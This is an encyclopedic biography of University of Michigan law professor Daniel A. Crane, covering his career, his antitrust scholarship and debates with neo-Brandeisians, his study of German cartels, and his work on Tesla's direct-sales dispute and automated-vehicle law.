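# Daniel A. Crane: career and work on antitrust, automated vehicles and artificial intelligence

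## Education, legal practice and university posts

Daniel A. Crane is an American law professor at the University of Michigan whose main field is antitrust, the law that protects competition between firms. As a competition scholar, he began studying the car industry because of state laws that stopped the carmaker Tesla from selling directly to the public. He then moved into the law of automated vehicles, and in 2024 he turned to how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect antitrust.

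### From Wheaton College to Cardozo

Crane earned his bachelor's degree, magna cum laude, from Wheaton College in Illinois in 1991 and his law degree from the University of Chicago in 1996. The dates come from the University of Michigan's *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2013), a set of papers for its governing board that gives the fullest dated account of his early career. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Daniel A. Crane Biography*, an archived note from about 2006, records that he graduated from Chicago with honours and was a member of its law review. Chicago's law school was also a home of the Chicago School of antitrust, which judges cases by their economic effects, but his degree doesn't show that he shares its views.

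After law school, Crane clerked for Kenneth L. Ryskamp, a federal trial judge in the Southern District of Florida. Law clerks research a judge's cases and help draft opinions. He worked in the Miami office of Morgan, Lewis & Bockius from 1997 to 1999, then joined Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison in New York as an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner. There he concentrated on litigation and antitrust.

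In 2003 he began teaching at the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law, part of Yeshiva University in New York. By about 2006 he was an associate professor there and wrote mostly about dominant firms' prices and discounts. In spring 2009, his last spring before Michigan, he taught antitrust at the Universidade Católica Portuguesa in Lisbon on a Fulbright scholarship, a US government grant for academic exchange, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group at whose events he has spoken. He has also held visiting posts at New York University and the University of Chicago, and the Mackinac Center lists another at the Free University of Berlin.

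### Michigan

Crane moved to the University of Michigan in 2009. On 20 March, in *Congrats Professor Crane*, the antitrust scholar Joshua Wright (2009) congratulated him on accepting the university's offer. The governing board approved the appointment on 14 May, and he was to start on 1 September as a professor of law with tenure, according to the university's *Regents Roundup*.

Crane became the Frederick Paul Furth, Sr. Professor of Law on 1 March 2013, for a first term ending on 30 June 2018. Under the chair's terms, preference goes to a specialist in antitrust or civil procedure, and the appointment can be renewed every five years. He evidently kept the chair past the first term, because an author note from 2019 or later on The Portobello Bookshop's *Daniel A Crane* page still lists him as the Furth Professor. The University of Michigan appointed him the Richard W. Pogue Professor of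 Law on 1 March 2023, for a term due to end on 29 February 2028. Both chairs are endowed professorships held by full professors, so his rank did not change.

He was also associate dean for faculty and research from 2013 to 2016. According to the University of Michigan Law School, he teaches Contracts, Antitrust, Antitrust and Intellectual Property, and Legislation and Regulation. In July 2026 the school's faculty directory still listed him as Pogue Professor, with no other post, and Leah Litman held his former associate deanship.

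| Dates | Position |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Bachelor's degree, Wheaton College (Illinois) |
| 1996 | Law degree, University of Chicago |
| from 1996 | Clerk to Judge Kenneth L. Ryskamp |
| 1997–1999 | Morgan, Lewis & Bockius, Miami |
| from 1999 | Associate at Paul, Weiss; later counsel |
| 2003–2009 | Cardozo School of Law |
| spring 2009 | Fulbright term, Lisbon |
| from September 2009 | Professor of law with tenure, Michigan |
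| 2013–2016 | Associate dean for faculty and research |
| March 2013 to early 2023 | Furth chair |
| from March 2023 | Pogue chair |

### Counsel at Paul, Weiss

Crane remained connected to Paul, Weiss after he started teaching. The Justice Department biography from about 2006 describes him as counsel to the firm, a title American firms give to lawyers who have a continuing relationship with them but are neither partners nor associates. A Universidade Católica Portuguesa profile, written after his move to Michigan, and ProMarket's *Daniel Crane* page both describe him as continuing in the role. The bookseller's note indicates that the connection lasted until at least 2019.

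His role at the firm seems to have lasted well over a decade, but no public record appears to establish when, or whether, it ended. His current Michigan profile does not mention the firm. The lawyer directory Justia lists the position as current, but it also lists the Furth chair as current, so the entry is probably out of date.

When the university proposed Crane for the Furth chair in 2013, it told its board that he was routinely hired as an expert consultant on high-profile antitrust matters.

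Readers of his scholarship have good reason to want to know about his legal practice. Large law firms earn much of their antitrust income from companies defending mergers or answering charges of monopolisation, and a rule that makes such charges harder to prove is worth money to those clients. A professor who argues for such a rule may be right, and may have held the view long before having any such client, but a reader who knows of the connection can examine more closely the parts of the argument that depend on judgement. Practice is also useful to a scholar, because someone who has worked on predatory-pricing cases knows what evidence companies keep about their costs. The published biographies do not link any particular client to a particular article. OurEnergyPolicy's *Daniel Crane* profile describes him as an independent academic on the Tesla dispute, which is probably his own description.

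His unpaid affiliations include groups with different policy leanings. Justia lists him as a member of the advisory board of the American Antitrust Institute, which favours vigorous antitrust enforcement. He also belongs to the board of scholars of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. He has been a senior fellow of the law and religion center at Emory University, which fits his writing on Christianity and economic law.

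### What antitrust law forbids

American antitrust law rests on a few short federal statutes, the oldest of which is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1, one of the Act's two main prohibitions, bans every contract "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover an ordinary supply contract, since a seller who promises goods to one buyer cannot promise them to another. The Supreme Court therefore held in 1911 that the Act reaches only unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, above all price fixing between rivals, and do not accept the defence that the fixed price was fair. The leading case on price fixing is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), on which Crane wrote a chapter for a book he edited. For most other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against whatever benefits the defendant can show.

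Section 2 prohibits monopolisation, but having a monopoly is legal. A violation requires monopoly power plus conduct that wins or keeps that power by some means other than a better product, business skill or luck. Nachbar (2026), in *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement*, concludes that because the law prohibits only conduct that harms competition, a court need not measure how competitive a whole market is. It must show that the particular agreement, practice or transaction changed competition, which for some conduct does not require precise measurement. But the causal link is essential, and a firm that reached its position without bad conduct does not violate Section 2, however large it becomes.

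By contrast, the government can stop a merger before it harms anyone, because the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers and acquisitions whose effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". Since 1976, the parties to large deals have had to notify the federal agencies and wait before closing.

The law relies on numbers to make difficult predictions. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, give two examples: a firm may count as dominant once its share of sales passes a set level, and officials may use an index of market concentration to pick out the mergers that need closer study. The usual index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two of them merge, the score rises to 40² + 3 × 20², or 2,800. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, officials presumed harm when a deal raised the index by more than 100 points to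 a level above 1,800, as this merger would.

That presumption comes from *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that a merger is presumed unlawful if it produces a firm with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration, unless the parties can show otherwise. The merged bank would have held at least 30% of its market. Lawyers still dispute whether market structure should carry so much weight, and the Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026) covers that dispute.

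Several bodies enforce these laws. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division brings civil suits and can prosecute cartels as crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914, brings civil cases, some before its own administrative judges, and shares merger review with the Division. State attorneys general can also sue, and so can injured customers and competitors, who recover three times their loss if they win. Crane has long studied whether having so many overlapping enforcers makes sense.

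### Harvard, Chicago and the neo-Brandeisians

The statutes leave much open, and economists and lawyers have disagreed over how to interpret them. The Harvard School was dominant in the 1950s and 1960s. Its economists, such as Edward Mason and Joe Bain, held that the number of firms in a market and the barriers to entry shape how firms behave, which in turn determines prices and profits. If four steelmakers share a market that nobody else can enter, they can easily keep prices up even without an agreement. Their remedy was to prevent concentration, mainly through strict merger rules.

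Chicago scholars thought this had the causation backwards, or might have. High profits in a concentrated industry could mean that the leading firms had grown large because their costs were lower, and breaking them up would then raise prices. Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that the law should serve consumer welfare alone, and courts increasingly adopted that language. The Chicago School also argued that if a court wrongly acquits a monopolist, high prices will attract new firms and correct the error, but if it wrongly condemns a price cut, every other firm will become wary of cutting prices and no market force will reverse that. This argument is strong where entry is easy, but the market won't correct a wrongful acquittal where entry is hard.

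The neo-Brandeisians focus on that weakness. They take their name from Louis Brandeis, an adviser to President Woodrow Wilson and later a Supreme Court justice, who thought concentrated private power endangered democracy. Their best-known members are Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, and Tim Wu. They object that a law focused on consumer prices overlooks harm to workers, suppliers and would-be rivals, and that a very large firm can use its wealth to influence politics in its favour. Defenders of the consumer welfare standard reply that a judge who must weigh prices, wages, small business and democracy together has no common measure for comparing them, and may protect inefficient firms at their customers' expense. In 2017 Crane took part in a Federalist Society convention panel on whether the standard was still adequate.

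Predatory pricing, which means cutting prices low enough to drive out rivals, illustrates the difference. By the 1970s the Harvard scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner had moved some way towards the Chicago view and proposed that a price should count as predatory only if it falls below a measure of the firm's own costs. Chicago writers doubted that predation made business sense, since the predator loses money now and must later raise prices without attracting new competitors. In 1993 the Supreme Court combined the two ideas, requiring plaintiffs to prove both a price below cost and a realistic prospect that the predator will recover its losses. Khan countered in her 2017 article on Amazon that investors may fund an online platform's losses for years, and that the platform can recover them in another line of business, where a court applying the test will not look.

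### Scale economies, network effects and natural monopoly

Much of the disagreement is about how often markets tend towards a single large firm without any misconduct. Economists have three terms for this. Scale economies mean that each unit costs less to make as a firm produces more. Network effects mean that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

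Suppose an online service costs $90 million a year to run, plus $1 for each customer, and 10 million people want it. One firm serving them all spends $100 million, or $10 a customer. If two firms split the market equally, each still pays the full $90 million but has only 5 million customers, so it spends $19 a customer. Together they spend $190 million to serve the same people. The fall in cost per customer as a firm serves more people is an economy of scale. Because one firm can meet this level of demand more cheaply than two, the market is a natural monopoly.

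Suppose there is also a network effect, and the service is worth $2 to each user for every million people on the same network. A single network of 10 million is then worth $20 to each user. With two separate networks of 5 million, the service is worth only $10 to each user. Since each firm spends $19 per customer, neither can charge enough to survive.

A rule requiring the two networks to connect would restore the value to $20 and let both firms barely survive. Customers would gain little from it, because competing firms could not charge less than $19 for long, while an unregulated monopolist could charge up to $20 for a service that costs it $10. Customers would do far better if a regulator held the single firm's price near $10, provided that the regulator knew the firm's costs and the firm kept improving its service without competition. Neither is a safe assumption. The saving from having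 a single supplier also depends on the size of the market. With 100 million customers, the cost is $1.90 each for one firm and $2.80 each for two, so the saving falls from $9 a customer to 90 cents.

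## Antitrust books and articles

Crane's early articles asked when, if ever, a dominant firm's discounts should be illegal, since a court that punishes price cuts may deprive customers of the lower prices competition should bring. That led him to ask who is competent to judge such cases. He answered that antitrust is largely work for experts, which drew him into a dispute about democracy that continues in much of his later writing.

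### Predatory pricing and bundled discounts

In *The Paradox of Predatory Pricing* (2005), Crane argued that a firm's rivals can use the ban on predatory pricing to weaken the competition that antitrust law is meant to promote. Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, because the Supreme Court's 1993 test is hard to meet. But even a hopeless suit is expensive to defend, so a firm that expects one may keep its prices up. This supports a narrow, clear rule, which would let a firm that knows its own costs tell which price cuts are safe. The argument's strength depends on how often fear of a suit stops firms from cutting prices, and nobody keeps a record of that.

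Bundled discounts, which give customers a lower price for buying two or more of a firm's products together, are harder to assess because they can shut out a rival even when the bundle is priced above cost. In *LePage's v. 3M* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against 3M, the maker of Scotch tape, for giving rebates to retailers that bought from several of its product lines. LePage's sold tape and had little else to bundle. The court did not require proof that 3M had priced below cost, although LePage's own economist conceded that the company was a less efficient tape maker than 3M.

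Suppose a dominant firm is the only maker of product A, which it makes for $40 and sells for $100. The firm and a smaller rival each make product B for $30 and sell it for $50. The dominant firm then offers A and B together for $120 instead of $150. A customer who needs both can buy the bundle, or buy A for $100 and get B from the rival. To match the bundle, the rival has to sell B for $20, which is $10 less than it costs to make. The rival is just as efficient at making B, but it doesn't sell A, so it can't spread the discount across both products.

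A court could compare the bundle's $120 price with its $70 total cost, and the discount would be lawful. Under the alternative discount-attribution test, the court subtracts the full $30 discount from the price of B, and the discount fails because the remaining $20 is below B's $30 cost. This failure reflects a real sacrifice. The dominant firm earns $60 when it sells A alone but only $50 when it sells the bundle, so it gives up $10 each time it uses the bundle to take a sale of B from the rival.

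The same bundle can also have an innocent purpose. A customer who values A at $75 and B at $50 won't pay $100 for A, but will pay $120 for the pair. The firm earns $50 from that customer, instead of at most $20 from selling B alone, and the customer gets A, which would otherwise have been too expensive. Crane's *Mixed Bundling, Profit Sacrifice, and Consumer Welfare* (2006) addresses how to distinguish profit sacrifice from ordinary bundling.

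In his main article on bundled discounts, *Multiproduct Discounting: A Myth of Nonprice Predation* (2005), Crane rejected the idea that they are a kind of exclusion separate from pricing. He wanted courts to judge them as they judge other low prices, by comparing price with cost. In 2007 another appeals court adopted the discount-attribution test in *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth*. That test would allow the rival in the example to bring a case, but not a less efficient firm that lost sales to a discount above cost.

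A cost test has drawbacks. A rival that makes B for $35 is less efficient than the dominant firm, but its presence may keep the price of B at $50. It may also be less efficient only because the discounts keep it too small to enjoy economies of scale.

### Who should enforce the law

In *Rules Versus Standards in Antitrust Adjudication* (2007), Crane described a "creeping transition" from fixed rules to flexible standards, under which courts weigh many factors after the event. He linked the change to the decline of ideology in antitrust and the rise of technical expertise. *Technocracy and Antitrust* (2008) examined the institutions that apply antitrust law. Antitrust had become a technical subject, but lay juries, generalist judges and private plaintiffs seeking triple damages still played a large part in enforcing it. In an American private suit, for example, a jury may have to apply a cost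 test.

*The Institutional Structure of Antitrust Enforcement* (2011) is Crane's book on the problem. The case for expert administration is that a standing body of lawyers and economists can learn from each case and plan a remedy that suits the industry. A private suit concerns one plaintiff's past loss, and the plaintiff may be a competitor that would prefer higher prices. Overlapping enforcers can also pursue the same conduct at once, with different aims. But the courts limit even an expert agency. Crane recounts how the FTC, after a run of defeats in court, largely gave up in the 1980s on using its own statute against conduct that the Sherman Act does not cover.

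Merger enforcement comes closest to the expert model. In *The Radical Challenge to the Antitrust Order* (2024), Crane examined the Justice Department's figures for 2010 to 2019. The department challenged 186 mergers and filed 101 complaints, but judges decided only six cases, five of which the department won. The parties to nearly all the others settled, changed the deal or dropped it. The department now employs about one economist with a doctorate for every six lawyers.

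Judges make most of the law in the rest of antitrust. Congress last made a significant change to its substance in 1950, and the Chicago School's ideas entered the law through court decisions. In *Antitrust Antitextualism* (2021), Crane showed that judges had also narrowed or ignored fairly plain statutes after the economic theory behind them lost favor.

### Khan's objection and Crane's reply

Khan (2020) attacked this settlement in *The End of Antitrust History Revisited*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* a year before she became chair of the FTC. The article is a review of Tim Wu's *The Curse of Bigness*. On its first page, Khan quotes Crane's description of antitrust as "less democratic and more technocratic". She thought he had identified the trend accurately, but that the profession was wrong to count it as a success.

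Her main complaint is about judges. They make antitrust rules with almost no reference to Congress, which she sees as a sign that the process lacks democratic legitimacy, and deciding case by case leaves businesses unsure what the law is. Many judges also cannot assess the economic evidence that now decides cases, so they rely on outside experts and on briefs from interested groups. An agency that makes rules gathers opinions in much the same way but has to follow public procedures. She wanted the FTC to write rules on unfair competition, which she believes Congress gave it the task of doing in 1914.

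AT&T's purchase of the media company Time Warner is her best example of experts going wrong. The government's economist accepted that one effect of the merger would save customers of AT&T's satellite service about $352 million a year, but he still expected the merger to raise prices overall, by about 27 cents per customer. The government lost the case. AT&T then raised prices, by half for some customers, and HBO, a Time Warner channel, became unavailable on a competing satellite service during a contract dispute. The case is stronger evidence against trusting economic forecasts in court than against experts as such, because the government's economist had warned that the merged firm would gain bargaining power and a generalist judge rejected the warning. The timing of the price increases also does not prove that the merger caused them.

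Khan and Crane both doubt that generalist courts are good at making competition policy, and Khan lists Crane's 2011 book among the most trenchant work on the subject. But they disagree about the role of experts. Khan thinks the purpose of antitrust is a political choice, and that the law should check private power even when consumers don't pay higher prices.

Crane answered her directly in 2024. He argued that power is relative, so an enforcer who wants to prevent domination must first decide what each side deserves. Existing law lets small shops band together against a large supplier where their cooperation increases competition, and stops them where it reduces it. A rule against domination has no such limit, so officials would have to weigh the merits of shopkeepers, suppliers and customers in every case. Crane also feared for the agencies' independence. President Nixon reportedly told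 the Justice Department to drop an appeal involving the conglomerate ITT, which had promised $400,000 towards the Republican convention, and lawyers have worked ever since to keep antitrust out of politics.

Sandeep Vaheesan, a lawyer on Khan's side of the debate, had already rejected the premise in *The Twilight of the Technocrats' Monopoly on Antitrust?* (2018). He argued that governments create markets, so antitrust is political whatever its practitioners call it. Crane responds that enforcers today at least do not have to explain, case by case, why they favour one social group over another. He admits that the change might only make antitrust look more political. But a reputation for neutrality has real value to a court or agency, so the point still counts in his favour. It does not answer Khan's charge that judges chose the present goal without asking voters.

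### The Chicago School, a source book and a textbook

Crane trusted expertise but did not accept economic theory uncritically. *Chicago, Post-Chicago, and Neo-Chicago* (2009) is his review of a collection of essays arguing that the Chicago School had gone too far. The "post-Chicago" economists had shown that practices Chicago writers thought harmless could exclude rivals under certain conditions. Crane complained that they were answering one set of untested theories with another that was even more tenuous, and he urged both camps to do serious empirical work. He also distinguished Chicago's confidence in markets from the Harvard School's doubts about judges and juries, and noted that both often lead to the same advice, to leave a business practice alone.

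In *Obama's Antitrust Agenda*, a 2009 essay that draws on the review, Crane wrote that people expected tougher enforcement under Obama because enforcement had risen and fallen before and because scholars had spent a decade questioning the Chicago School's assumptions.

*The Making of Competition Policy* (2013), which Crane edited with the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, collects legal and economic texts behind antitrust law. Hovenkamp's *Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement* notes that the collection includes a 1964 essay by the historian Richard Hofstadter. Hofstadter observed that Americans had once had an antitrust movement without prosecutions and now had prosecutions without a movement, a change that is the background to *Technocracy and Antitrust*.

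*Antitrust* (2014; second edition 2024) is Crane's textbook for law students. In an essay for ProMarket, he worried about who will teach the subject, counting only seven candidates with an interest in antitrust among 417 law professors newly hired over five years.

### German industry and the Nazi state

By the late 2010s the movement had revived, and some of its members, including Wu, argued that Germany's tolerance of monopolies had helped Hitler to power. Crane decided to test this claim. The idea had already shaped American law. In 1949 Emanuel Celler read a report to that effect in the House, and the next year Congress passed a stricter merger statute that he co-sponsored.

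In *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020), Crane used the histories of leading German firms and the files of the Decartelization Branch, the American occupation office responsible for breaking up German cartels. He found that big business mostly did not support Hitler before he became chancellor in January 1933, but that the extreme concentration of German industry afterward helped him seize and consolidate total power.

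The chemical company IG Farben is the main exhibit. In a December 2020 lecture, Crane traced its growth from a competitive group of firms before 1904, through two cartels, to a single merged company in 1925. German courts had treated cartels as lawful since the 1890s, and no law seriously limited mergers. By the 1930s Farben's market shares were very high:

| Product | IG Farben's share |
|---|---|
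| Synthetic rubber, lubricating oils, serums | 100% |
| Plastics | 90% |
| Magnesium | 88% |
| Nitrogen | 75% |
| Explosives | 64% |

He described several ways such concentration served the regime. Firms kept their monopoly profits in return for political support. The state could direct an industry through the managers of one company or cartel, and according to an American War Department assessment, the Nazis would have been "helpless" without the firms' bureaucracies. Farben's agreement with Standard Oil on synthetic rubber, and Krupp's with General Electric on a hard metal used in cutting tools, extended the same control into foreign policy.

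The change also took place within the companies, a theme Crane took up in *Democracy and Monopoly in Governments, Markets, and Firms* (2020). Farben reorganised its management in 1937 and 1938, and in 1943 a special decree, the Lex Krupp, allowed a single family member to own the arms maker Krupp.

Critics had attacked Wu's version before Crane published his own final version. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, quoted a passage from Crane's working paper about Farben's "early and critical role" in Nazi finances. The passage goes on to discuss 27 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler took office. That date fits Crane's eventual conclusion about the consolidation of power much better than it fits the claim that monopolists put Hitler in office.

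Even the narrower claim is hard to prove from one country. The Nazi regime made cartel membership compulsory in 1933, so it could evidently create concentration where there was too little. Crane's evidence supports the view that existing cartels saved the Nazis time by giving them ready-made organizations to use, but it can't show that a more competitive chemical industry would have resisted the regime.

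Crane concluded that the German case does not show that the United States needs radically stricter antitrust law, because most of the conduct that built Germany's cartels and monopolies would be illegal under current American law. A neo-Brandeisian could fairly reply that a prohibition helps only if agencies and courts enforce it.

Crane's chapter *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* continues this history past 1945. The Decartelization Branch wanted to teach Germans that "political democracy cannot long survive the disappearance of economic democracy". By the time it closed in 1949, its only major success was the break-up of Farben, and American generals had protected many of the other companies on its list. The chapter appears in *Antimonopoly and American Democracy* (2023), which Crane edited with the historian William Novak.

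### The neo-Brandeisians in office

When Crane wrote *The Radical Challenge to the Antitrust Order*, Khan was running the FTC and her allies held the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He used "radical" to describe the size of the change they wanted and said he did not mean it as an insult. He considered much of the argument over consumer welfare a distraction. Courts already count losses of quality and innovation as harm, as well as price rises that leave output unchanged. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down limits on payments to college athletes without suggesting that workers fall outside antitrust law. Crane argued that the real principle of existing law is competition, and that the radical step is to replace it with a principle against domination.

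His practical objection was that the reformers' methods conflicted. They distrusted judges but also disliked settlements, and a case that does not settle goes to a judge. In 2022 the Justice Department took four merger cases to a decision and lost three, after losing only one in the previous decade. Four cases is a small sample, and the count leaves out deals that companies abandoned because they expected a fight. Judges later blocked some large mergers, including JetBlue's purchase of Spirit in January 2024 and Kroger's purchase of Albertsons that December.

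His warning about FTC rules proved more accurate. He thought courts might well rule that the agency lacked the power to ban non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a competitor. In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas set the ban aside on that ground, and the FTC abandoned its appeal the following year.

Crane also disputed the reformers' diagnosis. They wanted more outright bans and less case-by-case weighing, which lawyers call the "rule of reason". One study found that defendants had won more than 99% of rule-of-reason cases. Crane replied that most of those cases concerned restrictions between a manufacturer and its dealers, which rarely harm competition. Monopolisation and merger cases involve similar weighing, and the agencies won 65% of their litigated merger challenges between 2001 and 2020. In August 2024 a judge used that kind of analysis to find that Google had illegally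 maintained its monopoly in search.

He believed the larger obstacle was the rules that make some conduct automatically legal. When the FTC challenged Facebook for refusing competitors access to its software interfaces, a judge rejected that part of the case because a monopolist generally has no duty to deal with competitors. The court therefore never considered whether the refusal had harmed competition. Crane suggested that European courts' willingness to consider that question helps explain Europe's tougher record against large technology companies. He advised the reformers to seek wider use of the rule of reason.

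The 2024 article is in tension with Crane's early work. Its list of automatic rules includes the protection for prices above cost, yet in 2005 he wanted courts to apply a cost test to bundled discounts too. The two positions are compatible, because a safe harbour can be worth having for price cuts but too generous for refusals to deal. However, the article does not say which of the immunities he would keep.

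### Tying and digital products

*Tying Law for the Digital Age* (2023) again addresses products sold together. A tie is a refusal to sell one product unless the customer also takes another, and it differs from a bundled discount only by degree. Suppose the dominant firm in the example above raises the price of A alone from $100 to $120 and keeps the bundle at $120. The rival must now give B away to match the offer, and if the price of A alone rose any higher, the rival would have to pay customers to take B.

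Courts have trouble deciding how harmful tying is. The Supreme Court still describes some ties as illegal in themselves, but it first requires proof of market power over the product that customers want, the kind of inquiry an outright ban normally avoids. In 2001 an appeals court refused to apply the ban to Microsoft's combination of its Windows operating system and its web browser, because adding features to software may improve it. Crane considers the doctrine self-contradictory and argues for rebuilding it with digital products in mind.

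The government asked for a jury in its case against Google over advertising technology, and Crane read the request as an attempt to get around judges. Google paid the damages that the government claimed, about $2.3 million, so a federal judge heard the case alone. In April 2025 the judge held that Google had unlawfully tied its advertising exchange to the software that publishers use to sell advertising space.

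## From Tesla's sales dispute to the law of automated vehicles

Crane began studying the car industry in 2014 because state dealer franchise laws, which govern relations between carmakers and their dealers, kept Tesla from selling directly to buyers in some states. He recalled in a University of Michigan Law School interview about *Direct Hit*, his 2025 book on the dispute, that he "had no background in that issue" and found it odd that a manufacturer could not sell its own product. He published a short article, *Tesla and the Car Dealers' Lobby*, in 2014, and made his full argument in *Tesla, Dealer Franchise Laws, and the Politics of Crony Capitalism* (2016).

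The law school also reports that he testified and wrote on behalf of Tesla and other electric-car start-ups, so he was an advocate on this subject as well as a scholar, whether or not anyone paid him. In the 2016 article, he thanked people at Tesla for their conversations and said the views were his own.

### The ban on direct sales

The laws date mostly from the 1930s to the 1950s, when General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated the market and most dealers were small family firms. The carmakers treated their dealers harshly. During a cash crisis in 1921, Ford made its dealers take 125,000 Model Ts and pay for them on delivery, according to the Cato Institute. All 50 states now regulate the relationship between carmakers and dealers. Many also barred carmakers from opening their own showrooms, because a carmaker could use them to undercut the dealers who had invested in selling its cars.

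That reasoning doesn't fit a company that has no dealers. Massachusetts's highest court accepted this in 2014, when it held that dealers for other brands had no standing to challenge Tesla. Michigan's statute allowed the same argument, because it barred a carmaker from selling new cars except "through its franchised dealers", and Tesla had none. In October 2014, near the end of the session, the legislature deleted the word "its" without debate. Governor Rick Snyder, who had once run Gateway, a computer company that sold directly to customers, signed the bill.

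Tesla avoided dealers partly because of how they make money. Crane put dealers' margin at 5 or 6 percent at most on a new car, compared with about 30 percent on servicing, and electric cars need less servicing. Dealers would also have had to promote electric cars over the petrol cars that supplied most of their income. When *Consumer Reports* sent secret shoppers to 85 dealerships that stocked electric cars, staff at 13 actively discouraged them from buying one.

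Antitrust law could not help Tesla, because the Supreme Court lets states suppress competition if they clearly declare that policy and supervise it. Crane thought constitutional challenges were only slightly more promising, so Tesla had to win most of its fights in state legislatures and agencies.

### The argument over prices

The dealers' main defence is that buyers pay less when several dealers sell the same brand. They argue that a carmaker owning all its shops would have a monopoly over its own cars and would charge higher prices. Crane replied that a carmaker already takes whatever profit its market power allows through the wholesale price, and that a second markup at the showroom would only reduce its sales.

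Suppose a carmaker builds a car for $20,000. Nobody will pay $60,000 for it, but each $1,000 off that price brings in 1,000 buyers. If the carmaker sells directly, it maximises its profit by charging $40,000, selling 20,000 cars and making $400 million. If it sells through a single dealer instead, its best wholesale price is still $40,000, but the dealer adds a margin and charges $50,000. Sales fall to 10,000 cars and the carmaker's profit falls to $200 million. Economists call this double marginalisation. If more dealers sell the brand, competition among them pushes the price back towards $40,000. The dealers are right that this competition lowers the price, but it only returns customers to the price they would have paid without dealers.

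Crane made this point in *Why Intra-Brand Dealer Competition Is Irrelevant to the Price Effects* (2017), a reply to studies that the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) had commissioned from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank. The studies found that prices fall when same-brand dealers compete harder. That finding compares two dealer systems and does not show what happens to prices when there are no dealers.

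The example ignores the cost of selling cars. If dealers can sell cars at a lower cost than a carmaker can, they may well lower prices, but the carmaker would then profit by using them and would not need a law to require it. This argument is the strongest part of Crane's case because it holds whichever side is right about costs.

The evidence on costs is poor. Crane relied on a 2009 Justice Department paper that put the saving from direct sales at $2,225 a car, or 8.6%, a figure from a 2000 Goldman Sachs report. At an FTC workshop in January 2016, where Crane also spoke, industry analyst Maryann Keller said none of the report's predictions had come true. She described how Ford had taken control of dealerships in five test cities, fixed their prices, lost market share and sold them back by 2002. A recent brief from the International Center for Law & Economics estimates that the dealer laws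 cost more, between $3,934 and $4,992 a car, according to Used Car News' *Report Criticizes Auto Franchise System*. But the brief updates the same Goldman Sachs study, so it adds little independent support.

The dealers' fullest recent reply is NADA's *Public Comment to Anticompetitive Regulations Task Force* (2025), addressed to the Justice Department. NADA cites research finding that competition between dealers of the same brand can cut prices by 4% to 5%, and a study by the consultants Oliver Wyman finding that selling mass-market cars through dealers is cheaper overall than selling them directly. According to that study, a direct seller's largest saving comes from ending competition between same-brand dealers. This is awkward for Crane because it suggests that carmakers do expect higher prices from selling directly. NADA also counts it as a benefit that dealers can adjust the price to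 each customer, though this is less attractive for customers who bargain badly.

NADA also argues that dealers have more reason than carmakers to see that warranty and recall repairs are done, because carmakers pay them for the work. Crane answered that federal law leaves recall decisions to carmakers and regulators, and that General Motors' deadly delay in recalling faulty cars happened under the dealer system. Both sides cite the failed electric-car maker Fisker. NADA says former dealers kept servicing its cars, while Crane pointed to outside companies that stepped in when owners were stranded.

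NADA's best argument is that dealers need protection from legislatures because they would risk breaking antitrust law if they jointly refused a carmaker's contract terms. That is a fair reason to regulate contracts between carmakers and dealers, but it does not justify banning sales by a company that has no such contracts.

After the FTC workshop, the trade magazine Dealers' Choice printed a response from NADA. It said the agency already knew the views of some speakers, including Crane, and asked why the FTC had not invited the Phoenix Center's economist instead.

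### How Michigan's dispute ended

Michigan refused Tesla a dealer's licence in September 2016, and Tesla sued the state that month on constitutional grounds. They settled on 22 January 2020, before the court ruled on the ban, on terms set out in the Michigan Attorney General's *Joint Stipulation and Motion for Entry of Dismissal* (2020). Tesla may run showrooms in Michigan, offer test drives, discuss prices, help customers order cars, and deliver the cars to them, provided that legal title passes in another state. It may also repair cars in Michigan if a subsidiary owns the workshop.

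The statute did not change, and the state's promise covers only Tesla, its subsidiaries and its successors. In *Reforming Michigan Vehicle Direct Sales Laws*, Crane described the arrangement as fragile. In autumn 2020 the dealers backed a bill that would have undone it, which passed the state House but not the Senate. Crane urged Michigan to legalise direct sales outright.

Tesla did better in other states, almost half of which had relaxed their limits for electric cars by 2021, according to the Cato Institute (2021). In the introduction to *Direct Hit*, Crane declares Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, the winner and notes that the company has sold more than two million cars without a dealer. That verdict is fair nationally, but in Michigan Tesla won a way around the law, and a new carmaker without a similar agreement still faces the ban.

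### The 2017 survey

Crane began working on automated vehicles while he was still writing about Tesla. In about mid-2015, before his main Tesla article appeared, he and two Michigan colleagues, Kyle Logue and Bryce Pilz, started a study of the subject. The university's Mobility Transformation Center, a partnership with industry that ran the Mcity test track, funded it. The three scholars circulated a draft, discussed it at a conference at the law school on 15 April 2016, and published the revised version as *A Survey of Legal Issues* in 2017.

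The Tesla dispute preceded this work and gave Crane industry contacts and knowledge, but no source shows that it prompted the work. The authors' account of the project's origins does not mention the dispute. The centre's sponsors included General Motors and Ford, which had both supported Michigan's 2014 bill, so he was hardly continuing Tesla's campaign. The sponsorship matters to how one reads the survey's discussion of subsidies and limits on liability, because the sponsors stood to gain from both.

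The survey's authors did not say who wrote which part. Logue specializes in insurance and tort, the law of civil wrongs, so the analysis of accidents should not be credited to Crane alone. The survey was a little out of date when it appeared. Its conclusion still invites comments at the April 2016 conference, and its authors treat federal guidance due that year as still to come.

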